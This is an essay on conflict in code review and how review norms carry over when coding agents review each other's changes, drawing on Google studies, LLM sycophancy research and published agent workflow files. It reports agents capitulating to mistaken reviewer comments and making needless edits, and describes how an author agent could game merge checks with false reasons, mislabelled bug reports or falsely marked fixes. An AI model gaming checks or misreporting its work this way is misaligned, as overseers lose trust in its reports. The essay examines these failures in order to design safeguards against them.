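Egelman and colleagues measured how often developers at Google experience pushback, which they define as needless conflict during a review. They invited 2,500 developers to a survey, and 1,317 completed its first part. Of these, 87% were at least moderately satisfied with code review, but 57% had a bad experience at least once a quarter, and 26% at least once a month. The survey didn't define "bad experience", and many were probably just delays, the most common problem in the examples developers volunteered.

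Conflict was rare in any single review. The researchers asked 606 authors about one of their own recent changes and weighted the answers to represent ordinary reviews. About 5% thought the reviewer had withheld approval for too long, 3% were frustrated, 2% reported interpersonal conflict and 2% thought the reviewer had asked for too much. Another 4% didn't feel positive about sending a similar change again.

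The team also looked for warning signs in Google's logs. It flagged a review if the two sides sent at least nine batches of comments, if reviewers spent more than 48 minutes on it, or if the author spent more than 112 minutes getting the change through. Each threshold marks roughly the top tenth of reviews.

| What the author reported | No warning signs | All three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frustration | 1% | 27% |
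| Interpersonal conflict | 0% | 22% |
| Approval withheld too long | 4% | 27% |
| Excessive changes requested | 1% | 16% |
| Negative feelings about similar changes | 4% | 8% |
| At least one of these | 7% | 49% |

The flags miss few cases but raise many false alarms. They caught 87% to 100% of the reviews in which an author reported a given feeling, depending on the feeling, but only 6% to 11% of flagged reviews involved that feeling. The first range is probably too high because the sample contained relatively few unflagged reviews. Egelman and colleagues therefore suggest that a bot could use the flags to propose a call or a second opinion, and they advise against reporting flagged reviews to management.

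Repeated rounds of review bothered authors more than the amount of time spent. When a review had many rounds and took the reviewer a long time, the odds of frustration were 21 times those for an unflagged review. When the author and reviewer both spent a long time but needed few rounds, authors were not significantly more likely to report any of the five feelings.

Developers also volunteered 210 examples of reviews that had gone badly. The four main causes were comments about code style, the tone of the feedback, reviewers who didn't know the codebase, and requests without a reason. Only tone is about manners, so a reviewer who keeps to the style guide and gives reasons for requests would prevent a good deal of conflict without trying to be nice.

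Some of the developers Egelman and colleagues interviewed stopped sending changes to a reviewer after a bad experience, or avoided projects that overlapped with that reviewer's. For *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (2022), Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues surveyed 93 software developers. More than half had received vague negative feedback in the past year, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate feedback. The researchers also found that women were less motivated than men to keep working with someone who had criticised them destructively.

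### What conflict does to the code

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues interviewed developers, who mostly treated conflict as normal. The researchers count a disagreement as a conflict only if it also involves negative emotions and behaviour that interferes with someone's goals. Many conflicts were about readability. One developer described a colleague who left around 50 comments demanding two spaces where the author had used four, although the company had no rule about it.

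Conflict was more likely when the change was large or complex, when a deadline was close, or when the two people knew different things about the system. Stubbornness also mattered, though the researchers suspect that the most stubborn developers didn't volunteer for interviews. Remedies included automating style checks so that nobody has to argue about spacing, agreeing on the design before anyone writes code, taking a break, and talking it over in person, which one team did over a beer.

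Conflicts led to better code and new team standards when people handled them well, but badly handled conflicts led people to stop contributing to discussions, pick reviewers they got on with, or leave. Avoiding conflict also causes problems. One interviewee described a senior reviewer who wants no tension and so doesn't review properly, which keeps everyone calm but doesn't improve the code. Two agreeable agents could easily review code the same way.

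People also give in without being persuaded. Another interviewee said that when colleagues force him to do something wrong, he does it as fast as he can to get back to the right way. He still remembers what he thinks the right way is. If an author agent gives in and then ends its session, nobody is left who intends to put the retry back.

### Rank, gender, race and age

Murphy-Hill and Cheng studied pushback in more than two million Google code reviews. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that code authors who were women, non-White or older faced more pushback than those who were men, White or younger, even after controlling for seniority and tenure. Senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of high pushback than junior ones. Murphy-Hill (2022), in *Using research to make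 code review more equitable*, estimated that the excess pushback took up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google.

We can't tell from logs how much of the gap between ranks is unfair, because senior engineers may write better code or get different tasks. Butler and colleagues tested for bias at Microsoft by having 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code, with each author randomly labelled as entry-level or principal. Reviewers rated the supposed junior's code as worse, less readable and less secure, and its author as less competent. The differences were small, at about 0.15 on a standardised scale for the code and 0.18 for its author, and reviewers left no more comments on a junior's code. By a rough calculation, bias of this size could explain about a third of the gap at Google.

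The experiment also varied whether the author had disclosed using AI, which made no detectable difference. Almost all the participants themselves used AI to write code. The disclosure described a person using a tool, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a change that an agent wrote alone.

### Hiding the author's name

A team can try hiding the author's name if it might bias reviewers. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which 300 Google engineers reviewed 5,217 changes with a browser extension that hid the author's name. Another 95 engineers reviewed as usual.

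When authors' names were hidden, reviewers at Google still guessed the author correctly in 77% of ordinary reviews, mostly from the part of the codebase or the nature of the change. They guessed correctly in only 5% of readability reviews, for which Google picks reviewers at random from a large pool. Hiding the name had no significant effect on reviewing time, and teams later undid no more of the changes than before.

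Asked about the main benefit of not seeing the author's name, a third of the reviewers who answered said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on who the author was. One admitted that he normally approves changes more readily from people he trusts, even when he doesn't fully understand the code. Asked about the main drawback, nearly half of those who answered mentioned missing context, such as how urgent the change was or how well its author knew the code.

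Reviewers could click a button to reveal the code author's name, and did so in under 1% of reviews. Sometimes they had a good reason, such as checking who was about to get access to a restricted system. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping the button and revealing the name after approval. They did not test whether anonymity reduces bias. Among reviewers, 31% thought anonymity had made their reviews fairer and 1% thought it had made them less fair, while code authors noticed no clear improvement. Google has since added an option for anonymous review to its review tool, which replaces authors' names with anonymous animals.

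### Which norms agents could drop

With these findings, the norms can be sorted by what they are for.

| Norm | Purpose | If both sides are agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never reply in anger | Protects people | Drop it, unless people read the thread |
| Raise bad behaviour in private | Protects people | Reverse it |
| Look for the constructive point in a harsh comment | Protects people | Drop it |
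| Comment on the code, not the person | Both | Keep it |
| Give a reason for each request | Both | Keep it |
| Settle style by a written rule | Both | Keep it and automate it |
| Hide who wrote the change | Both | Test it |
| Insist on a needed improvement even if the author is upset | Finds the truth | Keep it |
| Let facts overrule opinions | Finds the truth | Keep it |

The case for dropping the first three is that they exist because people get hurt, remember it and then review worse, whereas an agent has no working relationship to damage. Two of them could also do harm. Raising a problem privately spares a colleague embarrassment, but between agents it hides a faulty reviewer from the people who could fix it, so an author agent should report repeated false alarms in an open log. An agent told to find the constructive point in every comment will assume there is one. If a reviewer claims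 that a retry could charge the customer twice, the agent might add the useless payment guard described earlier.

The advice to "comment on the code" still applies to agents because it makes criticism checkable as well as polite. The author can check "this function takes a payment" against the code, but "you always forget about payments" gives them nothing to look up. The advice to insist on improvements also still applies. A reviewer agent doesn't worry about hurting anyone, but critics still drop valid objections, as Qiu and Gill's did.

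Courtesy already matters less when only one side of a review is human. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports that engineers found review by a language model much less emotionally demanding than review by a colleague, and one liked its "very neutral" tone. They also seemed to need less discussion before acting on its suggestions, which helps only when the suggestions are right.

A model with no feelings could still respond to a comment's tone or to who seems to have written it. This weakens the argument for dropping courtesy, which depends on tone mattering only through its effect on feelings.

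### Whether tone sways a model

Emotional language can affect whether a model abandons a correct answer, but the effect can't be predicted from how people respond to it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of challenging a correct answer. An emotional appeal made the Llama model give a wrong answer in 52% of cases and the Qwen model in 38%. For Llama, the odds of a wrong answer were four times higher with an emotional appeal than with a bare "Are you sure?" For Qwen, the bare question led to more wrong answers than either emotion or a claim of authority. A rule against emotional language would therefore have protected Llama but done little for Qwen.

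*Who Flips?* (2026) found that the wrong arguments models resisted were, on average, worded more confidently than the ones that changed their answers. This is relevant to reviewer agents, which usually sound sure of themselves, but it is only a correlation, and the confident arguments may have come with easier questions.

A larger experiment suggests that no single test will show how a model reacts to wording. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer, and others only questioned the model's answer. The models' ranking under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. A team that picks an author agent because it stands firm against "Are you sure?" therefore still knows little about how it will respond to "This is wrong, it charges twice."

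The amount of detail in criticism matters too. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) had seven small open models revise translations after criticism. The critic's score, main complaint and recommendation stayed fixed, and only the amount of supporting detail varied. Short feedback gave better translations than long feedback in all 42 combinations of model and language direction, averaging 83.3 against 80.7 on an automatic quality scale. The original translations averaged 83.5 over a larger set, so even short feedback roughly maintained their quality and did not improve it.

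This result comes from translation, and a programmer agent may need details that a translator doesn't, such as the line number and failing input. It is still a reason to limit a reviewer agent's comment to the claim and its evidence, without the paragraphs of qualification that a person might find considerate.

### Whether a "senior reviewer" label sways a model

Studies disagree about whether models defer to rank. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that this test made authority unconvincing because users vouched for themselves, their expertise often had nothing to do with the question, and "advanced" isn't a recognised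 rank. It argues that models do defer by rank when a prompt attributes the opinion to someone else with a real title in the relevant field, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question.

A label reading "Principal engineer, payments" on a comment about double charging meets all three conditions, so if the objection is right, rank should matter in code review. CAVE-BENCH, the nearest test with working agents, also suggests this, since accusations that invoked authority did the most harm. There seems to be no experiment that varies only the reviewer's title on a code review comment. It would be easy to run one by giving author agents the mistaken double-charge comment and the valid one about the missing pause, each either signed by a junior engineer, signed by a principal engineer or left unsigned.

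That test has to include the valid comment. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that authority cues made models change their answers more often, whether their first answer was right or wrong, so a senior label may also help get real bugs fixed.

Rank has more effect when several authorities agree. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), even the most resistant of five models accepted a wrong claim 61% to 62% of the time when several authorities backed it, compared with 34% to 46% for one authority. All five models also deferred more when the claim came after the question than when it came before, and a review comment nearly always comes after the code. If a team runs several reviewer agents on the same model, it should merge their matching complaints into one comment, because an author agent may treat five copies of the same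 mistake as agreement among five experts.

An agent's own account won't reliably show whether rank swayed it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) classified the explanations models gave after switching to a worse answer. When the wrong claim came from "experts", 76% of the explanations gave only after-the-fact arguments about the content.

### Hiding the reviewer from an author agent

Google hides the author's identity to protect her from a biased reviewer. For an author agent that gives in too easily, the team would hide the reviewer's identity instead. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested a similar change. Agents running the same model answered a question, saw one other agent's answer, and answered again. The normal prompt labelled the two earlier answers as the agent's own and a peer's, while the anonymous version showed both without labels.

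When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their model, the gap between the two is

Δ = [(*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>self</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>)] / *B*

Here *b* is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, *w* is the weight it gives to an answer because of its label, and *B* is its total belief across all possible answers. Without labels the two weights are equal, so the second bracket disappears. The first bracket should average to zero when all the agents run the same model. Any large gap in the labelled version therefore comes mostly from the labels.

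In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer. The largest gap was for Qwen-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels reduced switches from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced switches from wrong to right by only 14.9%.

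By the same logic as Lee's rule, that trade is worth making only if the author is right often enough. Suppose that, with labels, the agent is as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Anonymity then helps if the author was right in more than about 19% of the disagreements (the share *a* at which 0.643*a* equals 0.149(1 − *a*)). If the agent is instead twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, the threshold is about 32%. Human developers judged roughly a quarter of CodeRabbit's comments to be false alarms, which falls between the two thresholds, so anonymity could help or hurt with a real reviewer.

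Choi and colleagues hid who was "self" and who was "peer", which is harder in code review because the author agent's context shows that it just wrote the function. The team could instead give a fresh session the code and two unsigned positions, "this can charge twice" and "this only reads rates", and ask which is right. Removing only the reviewer's name and title is simpler but may achieve less, because *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* found that most conformity in models occurs even when a claim has no source.

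Hiding the reviewer's identity also discards information, as it did at Google. For example, a comment from the only person who has read the payment contract deserves extra weight. The reviewer can supply most of that information by quoting the contract in the comment, and the orchestrator can check separately whether the reviewer has the right to block the merge.

### Reputation and memory

Human norms also work because people expect to meet again. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite earlier research finding that open-source developers with a good reputation get faster feedback and have their contributions accepted more often. A developer who closes threads dishonestly or blocks changes for no reason risks losing that reputation. Google's warning that an angry reply stays in the tool forever relies on the same fear of harming one's reputation.

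Memory can harm reviews as well as help them. In Egelman and colleagues' survey, one code author suspected that a reviewer was making demands because of an argument over another project weeks before, and another said a reviewer was reopening a months-old decision. Agents that start each review fresh carry no grudges, but they also can't remember that the same reviewer raised the same false alarm last week, and they face no later consequences for being wrong.

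A team can build part of this from records by logging which of a reviewer agent's comments turn out to be right and withdrawing its power to block merges if too few are. One agent can review hundreds of changes a week, so its record becomes informative quickly. If 12 of its first 20 comments are right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The team has to restart the record when it changes the model or the prompt, because the new reviewer may behave quite differently even if it keeps the old name.

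This makes the orchestrator act on the reviewer's past mistakes, but it doesn't give the reviewer agent a reason to be careful, as a reputation gives a person. Author agents can inflate the reviewer's record by marking false alarms as fixed, so its verdicts should come from tests or from people who checked the claim.

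## Agent protocols that already use these norms

Some teams have written parts of these norms into their coding agents' instruction files. The public evidence is mostly these files and developers' accounts of using them, with very few measurements. But the instructions are specific enough to compare, and one team has explained what went wrong before it let its author agents object.

### A review loop that did not converge

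That team, at OpenAI, had Codex agents write its entire product, and reviews ran until every reviewer agent was satisfied. Lopopolo explained in his February 2026 essay that the team kept few merge gates because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". When a test failed intermittently, for example, the agents often reran it instead of holding up the change.

His essay doesn't explain what an author agent should do when it disagrees, but Lopopolo covered that in a later interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. When the team first added reviewer agents, Codex wrote a change on a developer's machine and pushed it as a pull request. Every push started a reviewer agent that posted a comment, which the author agent had to at least acknowledge and respond to. The author agent was "willing to be bullied by the PR reviewer", so some reviews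 never settled.

The team changed both prompts. It told the reviewer to lean towards merging and to leave out anything less serious than P2, on a scale where P0 means that merging would wreck the codebase. The team never really defined P2, but the scale gave the reviewer a framework for scoring its findings. The team also told the author that it could defer a comment or push back.

In Lopopolo's example, he might leave a comment that would double the size of a change when he only means it as a backlog item. An author agent will tend to do the extra work immediately unless someone tells it that deferring is allowed. The bullying he describes is therefore at least partly author agents acting too soon on sound comments, and he doesn't say how often the reviewer was wrong.

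A simple model shows why it made sense to change both prompts. Suppose a review starts with *n* comments, the author edits the code in response to a share *s* of them, and each edit draws *k* new comments on average. If a refusal draws no new comments, the expected total is

*n* / (1 − *ks*)

as long as *ks* is below 1. Otherwise the expected total has no limit. With three opening comments, an author that always edits (*s* = 1) and a reviewer that finds 1.1 new problems in each edit, the review may never end. If the reviewer reports only half as many new problems, the expected total falls to about seven. It falls by the same amount if the author instead declines half the comments. With both changes, it is about four. These numbers are invented, and Lopopolo reports none of his own, so we can't tell which prompt did more.

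The instruction to leave out minor findings depends on the reviewer rating severity accurately. If the reviewer overrates possible harm, as the models in the vulnerability study did, many trivial comments will still qualify as P2.

Leaning towards merging also suits this team better than most. Its product is a desktop application, and a person has to prepare each release and approve a basic test of the app before users get it, so a bad merge can sit in the codebase for a while without reaching them. Most human review happens after the merge, when Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to see where agents are struggling. A team that puts every merge straight into production has less reason to copy the instruction. Lopopolo also warns that his team began with an empty repository and that its methods may not apply generally.

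### Permission to refuse

OpenAI turned this work into Symphony, an orchestrator that gives every open task on a project board its own agent. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) explains that Symphony schedules and runs agents but has no built-in rules for handling pull requests or comments. Each team writes those rules in a WORKFLOW.md file kept alongside its code. Two teams running Symphony can therefore give their author agents quite different rights to refuse.

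OpenAI's Symphony repository also contains a "land" skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads to get a finished change merged. The copy in a public registry, Tessl's *land*, requires the author agent to accept, clarify or push back on each comment, and to announce its choice in a reply before it changes any code. A reply that pushes back must acknowledge the comment, give a rationale and offer an alternative.

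The author agent also sorts each comment into one of five classes: correctness, design, style, clarification or scope. It can decline a scope comment with a brief reason. To decline or defer a correctness comment, it has to validate first and explain why the concern doesn't apply. This puts the extra work where a wrongful refusal would do the most damage. However, the author agent does the sorting, so it can avoid that work by labeling a bug report "scope". The skill also accepts "test, log, or reasoning" as validation, so a fluent paragraph of reasoning might be enough.

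The skill also bars documentation edits made only to appease a reviewer. Extending the ban to code edits would rule out the useless payment guard from the exchange-rate example.

OpenSymphony, a separate project that reimplements Symphony's design in the programming language Rust, has a simpler rule. It treats every actionable item of feedback, from a person or a program, as blocking until one of two things happens:

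- The author agent updates the code, tests or documentation to address the item.
- The author agent records an explicit, justified refusal in the place where the item was raised.

The agent must check for feedback in several places, including the task's page on the project board, the pull request's general discussion and the comments on particular lines. It must reply to a line comment in the same thread, starting with either "Fixed in" and the commit's identifier or "Pushback:" and the justification. It then reruns its tests and repeats these checks for feedback until no actionable comments remain.

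OpenSymphony's rule that every item blocks makes refusing about as easy as complying, because the author can clear an item on its own either way. A loop that runs until the reviewer is satisfied makes complying easier, though it sounds less strict. OpenSymphony's agent also requests another AI review only after pushing new commits, so a round of only refusals doesn't lead to more comments. The land skill has the same restriction, which makes the model's assumption about refusals fairly realistic for both.

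Superpowers, Jesse Vincent's open-source collection of skills for coding agents, has one called "receiving-code-review" that concentrates on what happens before the reply. In its late-2025 form, the agent goes through six steps:

1. Read all the feedback without reacting to it.
2. Restate each request in its own words, or ask what it means.
3. Check the request against the actual code.
4. Judge whether the request is technically sound for this codebase.
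5. Reply with a technical acknowledgement or a reasoned objection.
6. Make the changes one at a time, testing each.

The skill also forbids replies such as "You're absolutely right!" That ban probably matters less than the order of the steps, since a model in the quiz experiments could open with a concession and still keep its answer. The third and fourth steps make the agent judge the comment before editing. An explicit question at this point might well help models like those Jaiswal and colleagues tested. If one item is unclear, the agent has to stop before implementing any of them, because the items may be related.

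### What it takes to clear a comment

None of these files can make a model follow them. A team can enforce part of a rule in software, as Bernstein, another tool for running coding agents, does. Under Bernstein's *review bot ack*, an automatic check looks at every finding that a review program has marked as one the author must address. The check passes only if each finding's identifier appears in one of two places:

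- in the message of a commit that fixes it
- in the pull request's description, along with a short reason for not fixing it

Otherwise the check fails and blocks the merge. Style findings and nits don't count.

This check, as described, looks for an identifier and a reason, so an author agent can't pass it after forgetting a comment or quietly closing its thread. But the agent can still pass by giving a false reason, which a program can't easily detect, or by putting the right identifier on a commit that fixes nothing. The land skill's monitoring program has a similar limit, because it treats a Codex review as resolved once the author agent posts a newer comment acknowledging the findings.

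OpenSymphony's agents may not move a change to the merging stage until a human approves it. The reviewer could search for the fixed "Pushback:" prefix to find the agent's refusals without reading every thread. But this search would miss cases where the agent accepted a comment it should have refused, because those replies appear under "Fixed in", along with the real repairs.

Bernstein's *review responder*, a second part of the same tool, sorts review comments without an option to push back on false claims. Its three classes are "address", "dismiss as stale" and "dismiss as a question". If a reviewer wrongly wrote "This retry could charge the customer twice", the tool would presumably put the comment under "address" and create a task for an agent to act on it. The agent might still notice the error, since a round can end with no change or with a request for a person. But a fourth class for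 false claims would be simple to add, and it would also let the team count the reviewer's mistakes.

Dismissing questions seems risky too, since an unsure reviewer may raise a real problem as a question.

### When an agent may ask a person

The workflows differ most on when an agent may interrupt someone. Lopopolo's agents escalate only when a decision needs human judgement. OpenSymphony's agents work unattended, and their instructions forbid them to ask a person for follow-up work. They may stop early only for something like a missing password or permission. An author agent that doesn't understand a comment therefore has to guess at an edit or refuse the comment. The person who approves the change can catch a bad guess, but only after the agent has done the work.

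Under the land skill, if a comment conflicts with what the user wanted, the author agent replies with its justification and asks the user before changing the code. If ambiguity blocks its progress, it assigns the pull request to the user, mentions them and waits. In this second case, an agent that is "confident you know better than the reviewer" may go ahead without asking, as long as it posts its reasons.

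This exception saves people's time when the agent's confidence is justified. But an agent that is confident and wrong won't ask, so the exception removes the safeguard from the refusals that most need it. A safer exception would depend on what the agent had checked. For example, the agent could go ahead if a test reproduces the behaviour it is relying on, and ask if its case depends on a claim it can't test.

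When a person rejects a change, the OpenAI team and OpenSymphony handle it in opposite ways. Lopopolo wants this human review to be a quick yes-or-no decision on whether the change is fit to merge. If it isn't, the team asks what led the agent astray, then Symphony throws away the pull request and the agent's working copy and starts again. OpenSymphony normally keeps the same pull request open, with the stated aim of preserving the discussion and the decisions. It restarts only if the whole approach is flawed, the branch has become unusable or the scope has changed drastically.

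Starting again with a new agent avoids a long argument and leaves the first agent's mistakes behind, but the new agent may not see the old review threads. Suppose the first agent correctly refused to remove the retry, and the team rejected the change for another reason. The second agent could then face the same mistaken objection without the first agent's explanation. The team has to save the useful reasons somewhere permanent before it starts again.

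Lopopolo's team has a habit of turning fixes into written rules, which helps with this. When a missing timeout set off an alert, he could ask Codex to fix it and to update the reliability document to require a timeout on every network call. The team gives such documents to the author agent and can also base a reviewer agent on them, so both agents can cite the same rule in a later dispute. One of the podcast's hosts objected that such a rule applies everywhere, while the person who wrote it may not have thought of the exceptions. An agreeable author agent is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a written rule now supports the reviewer's mistaken comment.

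### How the workflows compare

The table compares the workflows on the five elements of a pushback protocol: how comments are labeled, who must give a reason, how the author can respond, what happens by default, and where a dispute goes next.

| Workflow | Label | Reason | Answer | Default | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's product team, in Latent Space | Reviewer scores priority, with P0 the most serious | No stated rule | Fix, defer or push back | Lean towards merging | A person, when the decision needs judgement |
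| OpenAI's land skill, in Tessl | Author sorts comments into five classes | Author explains what it accepts and what it declines | Accept, clarify or push back, before editing | Comments hold up the merge until answered | The user, if the request is ambiguous or conflicts with their intent |
| OpenSymphony | None, so every actionable item blocks | Author justifies each refusal | "Fixed in" or "Pushback:", in the same thread | Items hold up the merge until answered | A person approves every change |
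| Superpowers | None, but the author treats outside reviewers more sceptically than its own user | Author gives technical reasons for objecting | Acknowledge or object, after checking | Stop if any item is unclear | The user |
| Bernstein | Must-address findings block and nits don't | Author gives a reason for anything it leaves unfixed | A fix, or an acknowledgement with a reason | The merge check fails | A "needs human" outcome |

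Most of these rules require the author to give reasons, whereas human norms also expect reasons from the reviewer. This is probably because a team controls its own author agent, while its reviewer may be a commercial product or a stranger. But OpenAI's product team writes the prompts for both the author and the reviewer, and Lopopolo doesn't mention requiring the reviewer to supply a failing case. The reviews that the land skill deals with do state the reviewer's method and guardrails, but these describe how the reviewer looked for problems and don't show that a particular problem exists.

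The land skill and OpenSymphony also have different defaults from Google and Nixpkgs. A comment blocks the merge until the author answers it, and the answer can be a refusal. This protects against ignored comments without giving the reviewer a veto. But a wrong refusal can get through if it is well written, unless the reviewer, a person or a test catches it.

No workflow in the table fully specifies what happens when two agents still disagree after each has given reasons. Usually, the author agent can act on its own answer, or a person decides. None of the workflows sends the dispute to a third agent told to run the disputed case.

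### What anyone has measured

The only published test of these instructions seems to be on the evaluation page for Tessl's *land* skill. Tessl ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three scenarios, with and without the skill. The agent averaged 95% with the skill, which Tessl reports as 1.90 times its score without it, implying a baseline of about 50%. The page doesn't describe the scenarios. Much of the skill covers other jobs, such as resolving merge conflicts and waiting for tests to finish, so the improvement may have nothing to do with pushback. Three scenarios are also too few to show much about any single rule.

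Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose 500% on some OpenAI teams in their first three weeks of using Symphony. That figure measures output, which could also rise if an author agent gave in to every comment or a reviewer agent approved everything. Lopopolo's team went from about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day in late December to between five and ten in early January, but he links the increase to the arrival of GPT-5.2.

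A proper test would also have to count wrongful refusals, because telling an author "you may push back" could easily lead to valid bug reports being ignored, as the instruction to stand firm did in Bui's study.

A team could run a better test itself. It would attach both mistaken and valid comments to finished changes with known faults, then give the same author agent several versions of its instructions. One would say nothing about disagreement, another would add permission to refuse, and a third would also require a check before the reply. The team would count how often the agent broke working code and how often it left real faults in. If the agent breaks working code after 17% of mistaken comments, as two of Bui's models did, and the new instructions halve that rate, the team would need about 240 mistaken comments for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the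 usual 5% significance level. A test of that size would take human reviewers months, but agents could probably finish it in a day or two.

### Three comments on one change

An invented example shows how the elements work together. The web shop wants its invoices to show how much of the delivery fee belongs to each item, so an author agent adds this function, which works in cents:

```
def split_fee(fee, items):
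    share = round(fee / len(items))
    return [share] * len(items)
```

The checkout code calls it:

```
if not order.items:
    return "Your basket is empty"
fees = split_fee(int(order.fee), order.items)
```

A reviewer agent posts three comments:

1. "An empty order will crash checkout here."
2. "With three items and a fee of 500 cents, the shares add up to 501."
3. "I'd call this `allocate_fee`."

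The first is a false alarm. Dividing by zero items would crash the function, but checkout rejects empty orders before calling it. The second is a real bug, because the function rounds 166.67 up to 167 three times. The third is a preference.

**An author that always complies.** The author agent makes all three edits. It fixes the rounding, renames the function and makes it return an empty list when there are no items. The push starts a new review. The reviewer now points out that with an empty list, nobody pays the delivery fee. This is true of the function, though it still can't happen at checkout. The author makes the function raise a `ValueError` instead. In the third review, the reviewer complains that checkout doesn't catch this error, so the author adds:

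```
try:
    fees = allocate_fee(int(order.fee), order.items)
except ValueError:
    fees = []
```

The reviewer is satisfied and the tests pass. But `int()` also raises a `ValueError` when it can't read its input. Before the change, if the delivery company had sent the fee as "5.00" instead of "500", checkout would have stopped with an error that someone would notice. Now checkout would continue without charging for delivery until somebody checked the accounts.

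The agent made five edits, and each looked like a reasonable reply to the comment before it. The shop needed only the one that fixed the rounding, but the thread would look like careful work that found and solved five problems.

**An author with a full protocol.** Suppose the team's protocol has all five elements:

- **Label:** the reviewer marks each comment as blocking or non-blocking.
- **Reason:** a blocking comment includes an input that fails.
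- **Answer:** the author checks the claim and posts its answer before editing.
- **Default:** the author decides about non-blocking comments. A blocking comment stops counting once someone other than the author confirms that the answer is right.
- **Escalation:** if the reviewer and author still disagree after one reply each, a fresh agent runs the disputed case. Questions about what the shop wants go to a person.

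The reviewer agent now has to write its first comment like this:

```
issue (blocking): An empty order will crash checkout.

Input: split_fee(500, [])
Result: ZeroDivisionError
```

The evidence is real, but it supports a narrower claim than the comment makes. It shows that the function crashes on an empty list, without showing that checkout ever passes it one. The author agent runs the reviewer's input, sees the crash, and then submits an empty order through checkout itself. It replies:

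```
Decline: Checkout rejects an empty order before calling split_fee.

Checked: An empty order returned "Your basket is empty".
Callers: I searched this repository and found only checkout.
Reopen if: Anything else calls split_fee.
```

The "Reopen if" line is based on the land skill, in which an agent that declines a comment offers either an alternative or a condition for revisiting it.

For the rounding bug, the author first writes a test that adds up the shares and compares them with the fee. The test fails, which confirms the comment. The author then gives the leftover cents to the first items:

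```
def split_fee(fee, items):
    share, left_over = divmod(fee, len(items))
    rest = len(items) - left_over
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * rest
```

A 500-cent fee now splits into shares of 167, 167 and 166 cents, and the test passes. The reviewer marked the comment about the name as non-blocking, so the author keeps `split_fee` and writes that the names of nearby functions also begin with "split".

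The reviewer agent can confirm the refusal by submitting an empty order itself. If it instead repeats that empty lists are dangerous, the dispute goes to the fresh agent, which submits the same order, gets the same message and closes the thread. The team ends up with one necessary edit, one new test and no changes to checkout. This takes a few extra messages and test runs, and possibly a third agent's time.

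A protocol with only some of these elements could still fail in this example. If the author were allowed to refuse but had no duty to check, it might dismiss the rounding comment because only one cent is at stake. If only the reviewer could close threads, it could keep the false alarm open indefinitely. Without labels, the author might spend another round on the name.

### When the confident refusal is wrong

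Now suppose a second agent is building a refund page in a change based on this one. When a customer returns some items, the page uses `split_fee` to divide the delivery fee among the items they keep. When the customer returns everything, the page passes an empty list and the function crashes. The first reviewer was right to ask that the function handle empty lists, but gave the wrong reason, since checkout was never at risk.

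The author's refusal looks as good as before. It includes a successful test and an honest search, which missed the refund page only because nobody had merged that page yet. Under OpenSymphony's rule, a "Pushback:" reply with this evidence would clear the comment, and the person approving the change might not know about the refund page either. The land skill's exception for confident agents would also let the author go ahead if it saw any ambiguity.

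The full protocol doesn't catch the mistake at this stage either. The reviewer and the fresh agent both submit an empty order at checkout and get the harmless message. More agents running the same test would only make everyone more confident, because the test covers only checkout, while the refusal also depends on there being no other caller.

The always-complying author does no better. Its first edit returned an empty list, which would at least have stopped the refund page from crashing. But its second edit replaced the empty list with an error, so a full refund would crash the page again. It also renamed the function, so the refund page would call a name that no longer exists. The page's tests would probably reveal the missing name quickly, but they might not include a customer who returns everything.

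The orchestrator can still limit the damage. It assigned both tasks, so it may have information showing that the refund page depends on this change. It could show the author the other agent's work before accepting any refusal based on "nothing else calls this". Searching the open changes for one function name takes almost no effort.

If the orchestrator doesn't do this, the team can still use the "Reopen if" line. When the refund page is ready to merge, a program can find its call to `split_fee`, match it to the recorded condition and block the change until someone answers the old comment. The team must store the condition in a machine-readable form and keep it after the first pull request closes. If the author wrote only "Pushback: empty orders can't happen", the program would have no condition to match.

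Once the thread reopens, the agents still shouldn't just add a guard. If the function returns an empty list, the 500 cents disappear from the calculation. The shop has to decide whether a customer who returns everything gets the delivery fee back, and neither agent can find that out by running code. This question should go to a person, with the two options and the amount at stake:

```
Decide: A customer returns every item. Who pays for delivery?

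Options: refund the 500 cents / keep the 500 cents
Waiting: the refund page
Now: split_fee crashes when no items are left
```

The person's answer also determines the code. The refund page can handle a full return before it calls `split_fee`, and the function can keep rejecting empty lists, with a comment that callers must pass at least one item. The next author agent to use the function can then see the condition without finding the old thread.
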